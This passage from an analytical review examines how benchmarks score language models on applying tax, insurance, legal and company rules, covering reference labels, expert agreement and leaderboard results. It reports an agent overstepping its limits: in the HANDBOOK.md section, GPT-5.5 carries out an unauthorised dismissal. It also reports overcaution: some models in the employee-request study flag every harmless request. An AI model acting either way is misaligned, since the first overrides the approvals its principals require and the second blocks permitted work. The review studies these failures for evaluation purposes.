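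*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) covers more subjects than the other three. It reuses SARA and the baggage cases from RuleArena, and adds housing law and immigration appeals.

| Benchmark | Cases | What the model receives | What it returns | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA (2020) | 376 | Tax sections, facts, question | An amount, or whether a statement follows | Match with the label |
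| RuleArena (2024) | 816 | All rules for the domain, facts | A fee, a tax amount or a verdict on a trade | Match with the reference, plus scores for rules used |
| OpenExempt (2026) | 9,765 | Statutes, the debtor's homes and property | Applicable laws, exemptions or amounts | F1, allowing 5% error in amounts |
| DeonticBench (2026) | 6,232 | Statute, facts, question | An answer, or a Prolog program that computes it | Accuracy within $1, or macro-F1 |

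### Models that write the program themselves

In DeonticBench, the labels existed before the programs. The housing labels come from an existing set of questions, and the immigration labels from the outcomes of 242 real appeals. A language model then wrote a Prolog program for each case, and Dou and colleagues kept the program only if its output matched the label. If a second attempt also failed, they dropped the case. A match is weak evidence that the label is right, because they discarded the programs that didn't match. The filter probably also removed many cases that are hard to encode. Of the 6,853 housing questions in the source, 5,314 remain.

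The immigration labels also lose some information, because the benchmark counts a case as "accepted" when the appeals office sent it back for another look. The office usually sends cases back because evidence was missing or the original officials made a procedural error, so some of these cases are closer to "cannot be decided yet".

Each model answered in three ways: directly, by writing a Prolog program without examples, and by writing one after seeing example programs. A program that fails to run counts as wrong. The table lists results on the benchmark's hard subsets and the highest-scoring model on each. The first two rows show accuracy and the rest show macro-F1, all out of 100.

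| Hard subset | Model | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA tax amounts (35 cases) | o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Baggage fees (80) | o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| SARA statements (30) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law (78) | GPT-5.1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

No method is best on every task. The subsets are small, and o3's score of 44.4 on tax amounts has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so most of these gaps are uncertain, but the improvement on baggage fees is too large to be noise. The baggage policy is the same in every case, so the examples show the model how to encode the rules it will apply. Examples help much less with housing, where the statutes change from case to case.

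The housing scores for direct answers are strangely low. Random guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would give a macro-F1 of about 50, but all eight models in the main comparison scored between 17 and 33. The models must be making the same kinds of mistakes, or the labels must be wrong more often than usual. Dou and colleagues chose the hard cases with an automatic filter and then had people check them. If the filter tended to select cases that models got wrong, it would also have tended to select cases with wrong labels, which the people checking would have had to catch.

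Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog programs for hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In baggage fees, at least 75% were errors of arithmetic or thresholds. In tax amounts, the most common error was recording a fact incorrectly, such as the filing status.

An organisation could use the same approach outside a test by having a model translate its handbook into code once, then running the code on every claim. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) distinguishes this "policy-as-code" from "policy-as-prompt", in which the model reads the rules afresh for each case. Its experiments use RuleArena, where rules depend on discrete facts, and PolyGuard, where they depend more on concepts. Code can compare a hotel price with $200, but if R1 allowed any "reasonable" price, a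 person or a model would still have to decide what was reasonable.

Automatic translation can introduce its own errors. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which turns written rules about access to computer systems into code, notes that repeated runs on the same text can give different programs. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) adds that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules, and that models sometimes invent plausible rules. Even R3 can be mistranslated. If one translation accepts a claim filed on day 30 and another treats it as late, both programs run without errors but give different rulings on 18 of the 144 travel cases. Comparing two translations is an easy way to find such disagreements, but someone still has to read the handbook to settle them.

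### From single rules to an insurance payout

*InsClaimBench* (2026), released in October, breaks each insurance claim into small judgments and computes the outcome from them. It has 3,780 invented claims for car, property and health insurance. At the bottom are atomic rules, statements that are either true or false of a claim, such as "the event falls within the waiting period". Claims experts and language models extracted these from policy terms, the law and the experts' own knowledge. Expert-written formulas combine them into three module judgments: eligibility, causation and coverage. In a simplified health-insurance example, the formulas include:

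causation = covered event AND related, reasonable and necessary expenses AND (outside the waiting period OR caused by an accident OR waiting period waived)

payable = eligibility AND causation AND coverage

Another formula gives the payout. Suppose a patient submits a bill of 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is outside the policy and 10,000 has been covered by other compensation. That leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the payout is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan, or whatever remains under the policy's limit if that is less.

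To create the claims, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote evidence that makes each atomic rule true or false and combined it into full claim files. There are 375 base claims, and each has variants in which the model altered the facts behind one atomic rule to reverse its answer. The formulas then determine which later judgments should change. Three of the six tested models did as follows, in per cent:

| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
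|---|---|---|---|
| Single atomic rules | 95.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Every atomic rule in a claim | 36.9 | 32.0 | 14.7 |
| Causation | 73.4 | 75.6 | 71.1 |
| Whether the claim is payable | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Payable or not, and the amount | 69.7 | 73.2 | 64.3 |

The fall from the first row to the second is mostly due to occasional mistakes compounding across a claim's rules. A claim has about 23 atomic rules on average, so a model that got each rule right 95.5% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would get every rule right in about 35% of claims (0.955 to the power of 23). GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.9% is close to that.

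Causation is the weakest module for all six models, with scores between 70% and 76%. *InsClaimBench* treats this as a failure to combine individual judgments into a larger one. But the models received the text of each atomic rule only when judging that rule, not when judging the modules or the payout, so they may have used an everyday idea of causation instead of the policy's own test. Four claims experts who checked about a tenth of the claim families scored 97.6% on causation, but they could see the rules. Rerunning the module questions with the rules included would show how much of the gap is due to reasoning.

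Models make further errors at the payout stage. In the benchmark's pairs of claims where a model judged every changed rule correctly and got the first payout right, the models still got the second payout wrong 8.7% to 18.9% of the time.

A model can also reach the right decision despite getting at least one atomic rule wrong, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on 48.2% of claims. This is partly because a claim is payable only if all three modules pass. If the claimant was never eligible, a mistake about causation doesn't change the ruling.

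The reference answers also contain errors, which can come from a badly extracted rule, evidence that doesn't establish what it should, or a faulty formula. The experts agreed with 94.0% of the atomic labels on their sample, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the full set, so when the best model disagrees with the reference on a single rule, it isn't clear that the model is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol might have had an advantage on claims it wrote itself, but when DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote them instead, no model's accuracy on payout decisions changed by more than 1.1 percentage points for any type of insurance. Only the simplified example has been published, so outsiders can't check the full set of formulas.

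### Household taxes without the rule text

The highest recent scores come from PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests how well models calculate taxes and benefits for American households. The reference answers come from PolicyEngine's software, which encodes tax and benefit rules. The leaderboard of 30 September 2026 covers 46 models, 100 households and 18 outputs, such as federal income tax and eligibility for particular benefits. GPT-6 Sol came first with 95.0% exact matches, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 93.6%.

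The prompt in PolicyEngine's test doesn't include the rules. According to PolicyEngine, models have no tools and use "only their training knowledge". A wrong answer could therefore come from faulty recall of the rules or faulty calculation, and a company can't infer much from the scores about how well a model would apply a private handbook.

The 95.0% is also a score for individual outputs. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of outputs right would get all 18 right for only about 40% of households. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that share, but a household filing a tax return needs every line to be right. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) scored complete returns, and in July 2025 the best models got fewer than a third of its simplified ones right. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that figure is for complete returns rather than individual outputs. It would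 also help to know how a program that always answered zero would score on PolicyBench, since zero is the right amount whenever a household doesn't qualify for a benefit.

Some of the ranking reflects how PolicyEngine sent its requests. Many models had to answer through a tool call, a structured message that software can read. PolicyEngine forced this call for three Claude models, and that switched off their extended thinking, the reasoning they do before answering. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that a forced call skips the thinking stage, so the model writes its reasoning into the call's fields and their contents get worse. Claude Fable 5.1 avoids the problem by rejecting forced calls with an error.

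PolicyEngine ran Claude Opus 5 again and let it choose when to call the tool. The model's score rose from 84.0% to 90.0%, which would move it from 20th place to 10th. The 6-point gain is larger than the 5.7-point gap between first and tenth place on the published board. Fable 5.1, which could think in both of its runs, gained only 0.9 points from the same change. PolicyEngine left the published scores unchanged and noted the new ones beside them. It plans to let every model choose when to call the tool in the next version.

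PolicyBench and InsClaimBench have the most current results for this kind of test. The best models get about 95% of household amounts right from memory in PolicyBench, and about 73% of insurance claims right in InsClaimBench when both the decision and the amount must be correct. The low scores in DeonticBench probably understate what the best models can now do, because they come from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

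### What computed rulings can and cannot establish

Computed rulings are most useful when a test needs many new cases. If old cases leak into a model's training data, the test's makers can generate new ones overnight. They can also change one fact in a case and know exactly what the new ruling should be, as in the insurance pairs. Paying experts to label the same number of cases would cost far more, and two experts might disagree.

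Repeatable labels can still be wrong, because a program with a misread rule produces the same wrong label every time. Xiao and Cai found faulty reference answers or programs in RuleArena, OpenExempt and DeonticBench. The best protection is probably a second program written by people who haven't seen the first. PolicyEngine does something like this by comparing its results with TAXSIM, a long-established tax calculator, and with a rules database from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Agreement among the three makes a coding error less likely, although all three could misread an unclear law in the same way. PolicyEngine describes its reference answers as "not administrative truth", and the same is true of any computed ruling until the responsible authority has confirmed it.

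The need to write code also affects which rules a test includes. For OpenExempt, Servantez and colleagues deliberately left out provisions with subjective standards, such as property that is "reasonably necessary", and rewrote others to remove ambiguity. This makes their reference answers defensible, but a high score is little evidence of how a model would handle the provisions they removed. InsClaimBench keeps the words "reasonable" and "necessary" in its health-insurance example, but only as part of one true-or-false rule. The generated evidence is meant to settle whether that rule is met, although in a real claim the whole dispute may be about what is reasonable and necessary.

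The cases are also tidier than real ones. *InsClaimBench* acknowledges that real claim files can have missing or contradictory evidence, which its invented files don't fully capture. *TaxBench*, which Columbia University's DAPLab is building, will address part of this by making the model ask for some of the facts it needs. It will have more than 500 tax rules and more than 50 taxpayers.

PolicyBench makes its cases more realistic by drawing households from survey data instead of inventing them. The travel company could do the same by taking prices and filing dates from last year's claims and running the program on those. The test would then have a realistic mix of cases, and a model that did well on it would probably do well on routine claims. It would still leave out claims like one where an employee attaches an email in which a manager says the hotel "should be fine", because someone has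 to decide whether that counts as approval before the program can run.

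## Tests whose reference rulings come from experts or real case files

A person can decide whether an email saying a hotel "should be fine" counts as approval under R2. But people disagree and make mistakes, so anyone relying on a test with human reference rulings needs to know how much the rulings would change if other people made them.

### From several opinions to one reference ruling

The makers of these tests usually begin by choosing annotators, who label the cases, and writing their instructions. Ideally, several annotators then rule on each case without seeing each other's answers. The makers measure how often the annotators agree and reduce the answers to one reference ruling per case.

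Suppose three accountants at the travel company read the "should be fine" email, and two of them treat it as approval. A majority vote makes approval the reference ruling. In adjudication, the accountants instead discuss the case until they agree, or a senior colleague settles it. This can catch a mistake that two of the three made, but it can also replace three independent opinions with the most senior person's.

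If annotators give scores, the test's makers can use the median, or middle score, so that one extreme score has little influence. The median works less well for rulings. If the rulings were ranked "approve", "cannot be decided yet", "refuse", and three annotators each chose a different one, the median would be "cannot be decided yet", even though two of them thought the case could be decided.

The instructions also affect whether the accountants agree. If they had to treat any vague email as no approval, all three would probably refuse the claim. Their agreement would show that the instructions were clear, but R2 would be just as vague.

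### Scoring compliance with the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) followed this process for the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess their compliance before putting them on the market. Little real documentation is public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, such as tools for credit scoring and exam monitoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five of the Act's articles, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

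The prompts steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation. The reference rulings come from human annotators rather than from the planned violations, because the model may not have followed the plan exactly. The six annotators were two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student, and they attended a training session on the Act. Three of them read each excerpt, spending about 20 minutes on it, then scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and wrote a short justification. They were instructed to judge by the cited article rather than by general ideas of good AI governance, and not to pick 3 just because they were unsure. The reference score is the median of the three scores.

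One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards. Its data came mostly from wealthy central districts, and it underestimated risk elsewhere. The provider had found the problem, corrected part of it and warned users about the rest. The annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 under Article 10, which covers data quality. The annotator who gave the 2 thought the provider's justifications were unreasonable but didn't give a 1 because the article has "few brightline requirements".

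One of the annotators who gave it a 3 wrote that the mitigation was insufficient and that the system therefore "does not fully comply". If partial compliance counts as non-compliance, that reads like a reason for a low score. The annotator seems to have rated how much of the article the system satisfied, but the instructions were to rate how likely it was to comply. A 3 can therefore mean "half compliant" or "could go either way", and the median combines scores with both meanings.

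Ten models then scored the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article in the prompt. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones. The other columns show the percentage of each model's scores that equalled, exceeded or fell below the experts' median.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as median | Higher (more lenient) | Lower (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
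| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 40.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Five of the ten models were more lenient than the experts on average. o3-mini was the most lenient, so a company using it to check its own documents would often get false reassurance. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" cut its average excess from 0.458 points to 0.125, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. The prompt made the model stricter overall but no better at telling good documentation from bad.

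GPT-4o still had a kappa of 0.654 when the prompt gave only the article's number, not its text. It evidently knew a fair amount about the Act already, so its score when given the text doesn't show how well it would apply a policy it had never seen. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### The ceiling that expert disagreement sets

Marino and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with one another using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several annotators and an ordered scale:

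alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha, which measures how well the experts agree with one another, was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. A model's kappa can be higher than alpha, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was at 0.863, because it compares the model with the median of three experts, and taking the median removes some of each expert's quirks.

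A standard formula from the theory of psychological testing gives a rough idea of the real ceiling. If one expert's scores have reliability r, the average of three experts has reliability:

3r / (1 + 2r) = (3 × 0.651) / (1 + 2 × 0.651) = 0.85

A fourth expert's scores should then have a correlation with that average of about √(0.651 × 0.85) = 0.74. A model that perfectly captured the experts' shared view would reach only about √0.85 = 0.92, because the reference itself contains noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank correlation with the median was 0.856, so it probably followed the median more closely than a typical fourth expert would, but it was still below 0.92. The 0.74 and 0.92 are only estimates, which treat alpha as a reliability and the median as an average, and assume that the experts' errors are random and unrelated.

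That last assumption is doubtful, because one annotator had a bias of −0.917 points and another of +0.600. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them, which seems right, because dropping annotators after seeing their answers is an easy way to raise agreement, and the strict annotator may have been reading the Act correctly.

Marino and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, giving models and experts the same task on 60 items. For each of the three expert annotators, they tested whether a model's scores were close enough to the other two's for the model to replace that annotator. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. The result supports using the best models as an extra opinion, at least on invented documents. It can't show that the models read the Act correctly, because if the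 experts shared a misreading, they would agree with each other and a model that read the Act correctly would score worse.

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which annotators give the same answer, can be even more misleading than alpha. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether each step of legal reasoning occurred in model answers on European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. This can happen if nearly every step occurred, because annotators who almost always answer "yes" will agree about 96.5% of the time by chance. With so few "no" answers, neither figure is good evidence of how well annotators would agree on a doubtful step.

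### Employees' requests to an AI system

For a company's own policies, the person who writes a case can also decide its reference ruling. Cisneros-Velarde did this for 225 requests that employees might send to a technology company's AI system. The company's nine prohibitions don't overlap, and each bad request breaks exactly one by design. This makes scoring simple, but a real request could easily break two rules, for example by including a script that extracts customer data.

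A model gets credit for a bad request only if it names the right prohibition, and for a harmless request only if it raises no objection. The paper tests six open-weight models because its scenario is a company running a small checker on its own computers. The best accuracy was 55.11%, by gpt-oss-120B with all nine prohibitions in one prompt. That is only about two percentage points better than a program that approved everything, since about 53% of the requests are harmless.

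This undermines Cisneros-Velarde's recommendation to consider smaller models, which is based partly on Gemma 3 1B reaching 53.33% with one of the more elaborate methods. In that run, the model called 96.44% of all requests compliant and correctly identified only 2 of the 225 as breaking a particular rule. With the single prompt, gpt-oss-120B correctly identified 59 violations but also objected to 55 harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence for small models. Its average F1 across the nine prohibitions reached 0.364, against 0.399 for gpt-oss-120B.

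Checking one prohibition at a time lowered accuracy for every model that had scored above zero with the single prompt, except Llama 3.3 70B. Three of the six models objected to every harmless request and had zero accuracy. This is partly because a harmless request has to pass nine separate checks, so even occasional mistakes add up. Asking whether the request was associated with the forbidden action, instead of whether it complied with the rule, helped, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from zero to 45.33%.

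The finer breakdown of errors needs some care because a few entries are impossible under the paper's own definitions. For example, the paper reports that, under one method, harmless requests wrongly flagged by Gemma 3 4B make up 100% of all requests.

### Handbooks that change from task to task

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on rules much longer than the nine prohibitions. Experts in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources adapted real policies into ten handbooks for fictional companies, each 20 to 124 pages long. The agent gets an office task, such as handling the day's email, along with the company's handbook and files, and mock email, chat and calendar accounts.

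Each of the 65 tasks has its own altered version of a handbook. The changes affect the rules that decide the task, such as who may authorise a dismissal, or whether a lab result stays valid for six months or twelve. A model that relies on another version or on the usual industry rule will therefore get the task wrong. In the travel handbook, this would mean lowering the R1 limit to $175 in one task and raising it to $230 in the next, then submitting a $200 hotel bill in both.

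The experts who built each task also drafted its scoring criteria, and a program applies them to the state of the files and accounts at the end of a run. Of the 824 criteria, 592 check that the agent did what the handbook requires, and the other 232 check for actions it should not have taken. In a task about scheduling three exit interviews, for example, the calendar must end up with exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus the interviews. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

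These tasks also test how an agent carries out its decision, since it can decide correctly and then schedule a meeting for the wrong time. But many of them depend on a ruling, and in several the right ruling is to stop. One handbook allows an involuntary dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people. A vice-president who is not one of them sends an email ordering an immediate dismissal. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that the researchers examined. In one run it searched for the authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead.

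In another task, lab results expire after six months, and the patient's are one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the lab file. A question that stated the rule and both dates would probably have been easy for it. The agent failed because it never compared the dates, and a test that puts all the relevant facts in the prompt can't detect that kind of failure.

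In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of 30 model configurations, passing 36.2% of runs. Many runs failed only narrowly. Allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. Panavas and colleagues argue that this is not very reassuring, because the missed criterion is often the approval or hold that the handbook is meant to enforce.

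Scores have risen quickly since then. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also has the current leaderboard for the handbook test, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 52.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 47.7%. Most of that gain is probably real, but the researchers released all 65 tasks along with their altered handbooks. Altering the rules stops a model from relying on a different version, but it doesn't help if the exact task is in the training data. Testing models on new, private alterations would show how much of the gain comes from better reading.

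### Loan applications at an Austrian bank

Every case so far was written for a test, but Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, used 11 real corporate loan applications from Erste Bank, where she was an intern. Claude Opus 4.8 first extracted rules about what an application must contain from the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending policy. Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three of five runs. The model then checked every application against every rule, for a total of 396 checks.

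The model marked 290 checks as compliant, 38 as non-compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing manual review. A policy exception is a departure from the rules that the bank may permit but must record. The applications had 13 known exceptions, and the model found 11, or 85%. With only 13 known exceptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

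In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application had already disclosed it. That is more a disagreement about what the label means than a reading error. In the other, the application lacked covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to the lender, such as keeping its debt below a certain level. The end of the file listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model failed to identify which loan they applied to.

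The model also found exceptions that nobody had recorded, including missing collateral. If Voboril had treated the bank's records as a complete reference, these correct findings would have counted as false alarms. Incomplete reference citations cause the same problem, but missing exceptions are harder to fix because someone has to reread the whole file to find what the original reviewers overlooked.

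Voboril and an expert examined only selected findings because checking all of them would have taken too much work. They found some false alarms, but the total is unknown. At least 11 of the 41 exception flags were right, so the precision of those flags could be anything from 27% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, reviewers would waste much of their time on false alarms. Voboril prefers a system that flags too much to one that overlooks violations, but without a false-alarm rate the bank can't tell how much reviewer time that preference would waste. Having an expert check a random sample of the flags and another of the 290 compliant results would give rough estimates of the false alarms and missed violations.

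Gaps in real files can also affect the ruling. The model marked one application as non-compliant because it lacked an industry risk analysis. Voboril counts this as correct, but explains that the model hadn't received all the documents. If the analysis was in another file, "missing information" would have been the better answer. The bank's employees could check with a quick search, but the model couldn't.

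### Insurance appeals as reference rulings

Archives of past decisions contain far more cases than experts could label for a test. For *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) collected 73,987 summaries of appeals against US health insurers from public databases in New York and California. In each appeal, independent medical reviewers had upheld or overturned the insurer's refusal. In the test, a model must predict the outcome of an appeal from its background.

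The summaries usually reveal the outcome, so they need editing first. In 1,000 summaries, Gartner marked by hand the background a patient could have known before appealing, then trained a small language model to extract it from the rest. He trained another model to label backgrounds as insufficient unless they named both the treatment and the illness. The outcomes in this test are real decisions, but most of the "insufficient" labels are a model's predictions.

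The most accurate model, a small one that Gartner trained on other appeals from the same databases, got 74.0% right. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was given only two examples, got 53.2%, while always answering "upheld" would have scored 53.1%.

The 74% result is useful to a patient deciding whether to appeal, but it is weak evidence that the model can apply insurance rules. The model receives neither the patient's contract nor the insurer's medical policy, and it can do well by learning which treatments tend to win. Under one group of California plans, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. A model that had learned only that pattern would be right about most of those appeals without having learned why patients won them.

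Gartner says that the test covers only whether reviewers would overturn a refusal, not whether they should. Reviewers can be biased or mistaken, and a model trained on their decisions will learn their biases. A model that applied the rules better than the reviewers would lose marks whenever it corrected their mistakes.

A sound decision can be a bad reference if the model sees less of the case than the original reviewers did. They had medical charts and could ask for more information. In one appeal about an antibody treatment called Octagam, the extracted background includes only the fact that an enrollee requested it. Gartner's classifier labelled that case "insufficient", but he acknowledges that the descriptions are always too brief for a proper ruling. If the question were what the policy requires, "cannot be decided yet" would be right for nearly every case, yet only 175 of the 9,745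 test cases have that kind of reference answer.

The Octagam appeal also divided the reviewers. Two of the three favoured the patient, but the reference ruling is simply "overturned", as it would be for a unanimous decision. Before using old decisions as references, a test's makers could give new experts the full file and the policy without the outcome, and keep only the cases where they reach the same ruling as the original reviewers. That would remove many mistakes, but also most of the cases that divide competent reviewers.

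### Rules with no single right ruling

Some of that disagreement comes from the rules themselves rather than from anyone's mistake. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have "open texture", meaning a core of clear cases and a fringe where the rule doesn't settle the answer. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a toy car or a bicycle. Hart thought that in such unclear cases a judge has discretion and has to choose, guided by the purpose of the rule and other considerations.

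Suppose R1 allowed any "reasonable" hotel price. A $2,000 room would clearly break the rule and a $90 room would satisfy it. But two sensible managers could disagree about a $260 room in a city where most cost $220, without either misreading the handbook. If Hart is right, a test that marks one of them wrong measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference ruling.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Even if he was right, test makers would still need a way to find that answer, and experts who disagree about a case are likely to disagree about which answer fits best.

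Models can't easily settle the matter either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge would normally weigh several readings and justify choosing one, but the model gave a flat yes or a flat no depending on the prompt. Models also don't reliably reflect how most people use a word. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that their answers to legal interpretation questions correlated at best moderately with people's answers.

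OpenExempt leaves out open texture and tests only cases with a clear answer. Another method is to keep the vague rule but use only cases on which the experts agree, so the $90 and $2,000 rooms would stay and the $260 room would go. This gives defensible labels and still tests whether a model understands the vague word. But three experts aren't enough to identify the clear cases. If opinion on a case is evenly divided, three randomly chosen experts will still agree a quarter of the time. With seven experts, this falls to under 2%. The score also doesn't measure how a model handles disputed cases, where a company may most want help.

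Another option is to accept more than one ruling. For the $260 room, both approval and refusal could earn full marks, while approval of the $2,000 room would still be wrong. This is fair to the model, but a yes-or-no case in which both answers are acceptable can't distinguish a good model from random guessing. Accepting both answers also gives full marks to a model that approves one employee's $260 room and refuses an identical claim the next day. A test could catch this inconsistency by repeating the case with a different name and requiring the same ruling. It could also require the model to say that the rule leaves room for judgment.

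That statement differs from a missing-information flag. Everyone may know all the facts and still disagree about whether the price is "reasonable". Asking the employee for more documents would only waste time, so the useful response is to refer the claim to someone with the authority to decide.

The remaining option is to score the model against the spread of expert opinion. The model gives a probability for each ruling, and the grader compares it with every expert's answer. Suppose two of three experts would approve the $260 room. A model that gives approval a probability of 1 has squared errors of 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.33. A model that gives approval a probability of two-thirds has an average of 0.22, the lowest possible. The method rewards a model for reflecting disagreement among the experts, which a median discards. In AIReg-Bench, the experts scored one credit-scoring excerpt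 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answers 1 gets the largest possible error, even though one of the three experts gave the same score.

Scoring a model against the spread of expert opinion takes more experts than most test developers can afford to hire. With only three, an even split in the profession will always look like a majority for one side. This method also treats every difference between experts as legitimate, although some of the spread in AIReg-Bench came from one strict and one lenient annotator, and some experts may have missed a sentence. If the annotators read each other's justifications and scored again, they would correct some of these slips, and the remaining disagreement would better show where the rule is open to interpretation.

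## Tests that check which rule the model cites

Written policies usually number their rules, so experts can often agree on which rule to cite even when they can't agree on the ruling. For example, two managers who disagree about whether a $260 room is "reasonable" would both cite R1. A program can then check the model's citation against the agreed one. Test makers still have to decide what counts as a match, and it is unclear how much a correct citation proves about how a model reached its ruling.

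### From a sentence to a matched rule

A grader first has to extract the cited rules from the model's answer. The easiest way is to require a fixed citation format. In a recent challenge on the EU AI Act, the German company regenold required systems to cite provisions in an exact format, such as "Article 50.4" or "Annex IV.2". Another way is to give every rule in the prompt an identifier for the model to copy. If the model cites rules in ordinary prose, a program has to find them in the text.

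Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, built such a program for Taiwanese law. It extracts the name of the code, the article number, and any suffix, paragraph and item. The name matters because different codes reuse the same numbers. When a sentence gives only a number, the program can carry the name over from the text just before it. A suffix marks a separate article, so the program never accepts Article 1101-1 for Article 1101, or the reverse. It also compares full article numbers, so "Article 27" doesn't match "Article 271".

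*LegalCiteBench* (2026), which tests citations of court cases, uses a looser rule for some tasks. A citation is correct if it contains the reference citation or is contained in it. This allows small omissions in a long case citation, but if the rule were applied to article numbers as plain text, it would match 27 with 271.

Citations can also differ in their level of detail. If the reference citation is a whole article, both Liao and regenold accept a paragraph within it, since the model has only been more specific. It is harder to judge a model that cites the whole article when one paragraph governs the case, because the article is correct but the reader still has to find the paragraph that applies.

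If a test includes several acceptable sets of rules, the grader can compare the model's citation with each set and keep the best score. For the claim that is both late and too expensive, one set is R3 and R4, and the other is R1 and R2. A model that cites R2 and R3 has cited half of each set and gets an F1 of 0.50. If the grader pooled all four rules and accepted a citation of any one of them, a model could pass by citing only R4, the medical-leave exception, which doesn't justify a refusal on its own.

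### 110 questions about the EU AI Act

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports the results of regenold's challenge, in which eight systems answered 110 open-ended questions. Five were assistants that companies or a university lab had built for regulatory work. Three were off-the-shelf baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts, and an unnamed model with built-in search. Some questions are only about the Act's contents. Others describe an organisation and require the system to work out what it must do, which is close to giving a ruling.

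The challenge scores citations in two ways. Reference correctness is ordinary citation recall. Reference conciseness falls as a system adds references that the grader didn't expect:

reference conciseness = expected references / (expected references + extra references)

Loose correctness compares only the article or annex, while strict correctness also compares the first level below it. The table shows both scores for three answers by the assistant from Pharos Labs, the winner of the challenge.

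| Expected | Cited | Loose | Strict | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex VII.5 | Annex VII | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Articles 50.1 and 50.4 | Article 50.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Articles 43.3 and 71.1 | Articles 43.3 and 49.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Conciseness differs from precision, so the conciseness score is meaningful only alongside reference correctness. Under this formula, an answer with no citations gets a perfect score. If the grader expected one reference, an answer with one wrong citation scores 0.50, although its precision is zero.

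The next table gives the challenge's easy-mode results as percentages. An answer counts as correct only if GPT-5.4 judges that it meets every criterion the experts wrote for the question.

| System | Correct answers | References, loose | References, strict | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 83.4 |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 53.2 |
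| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 99.1 | 89.7 | 52.3 |
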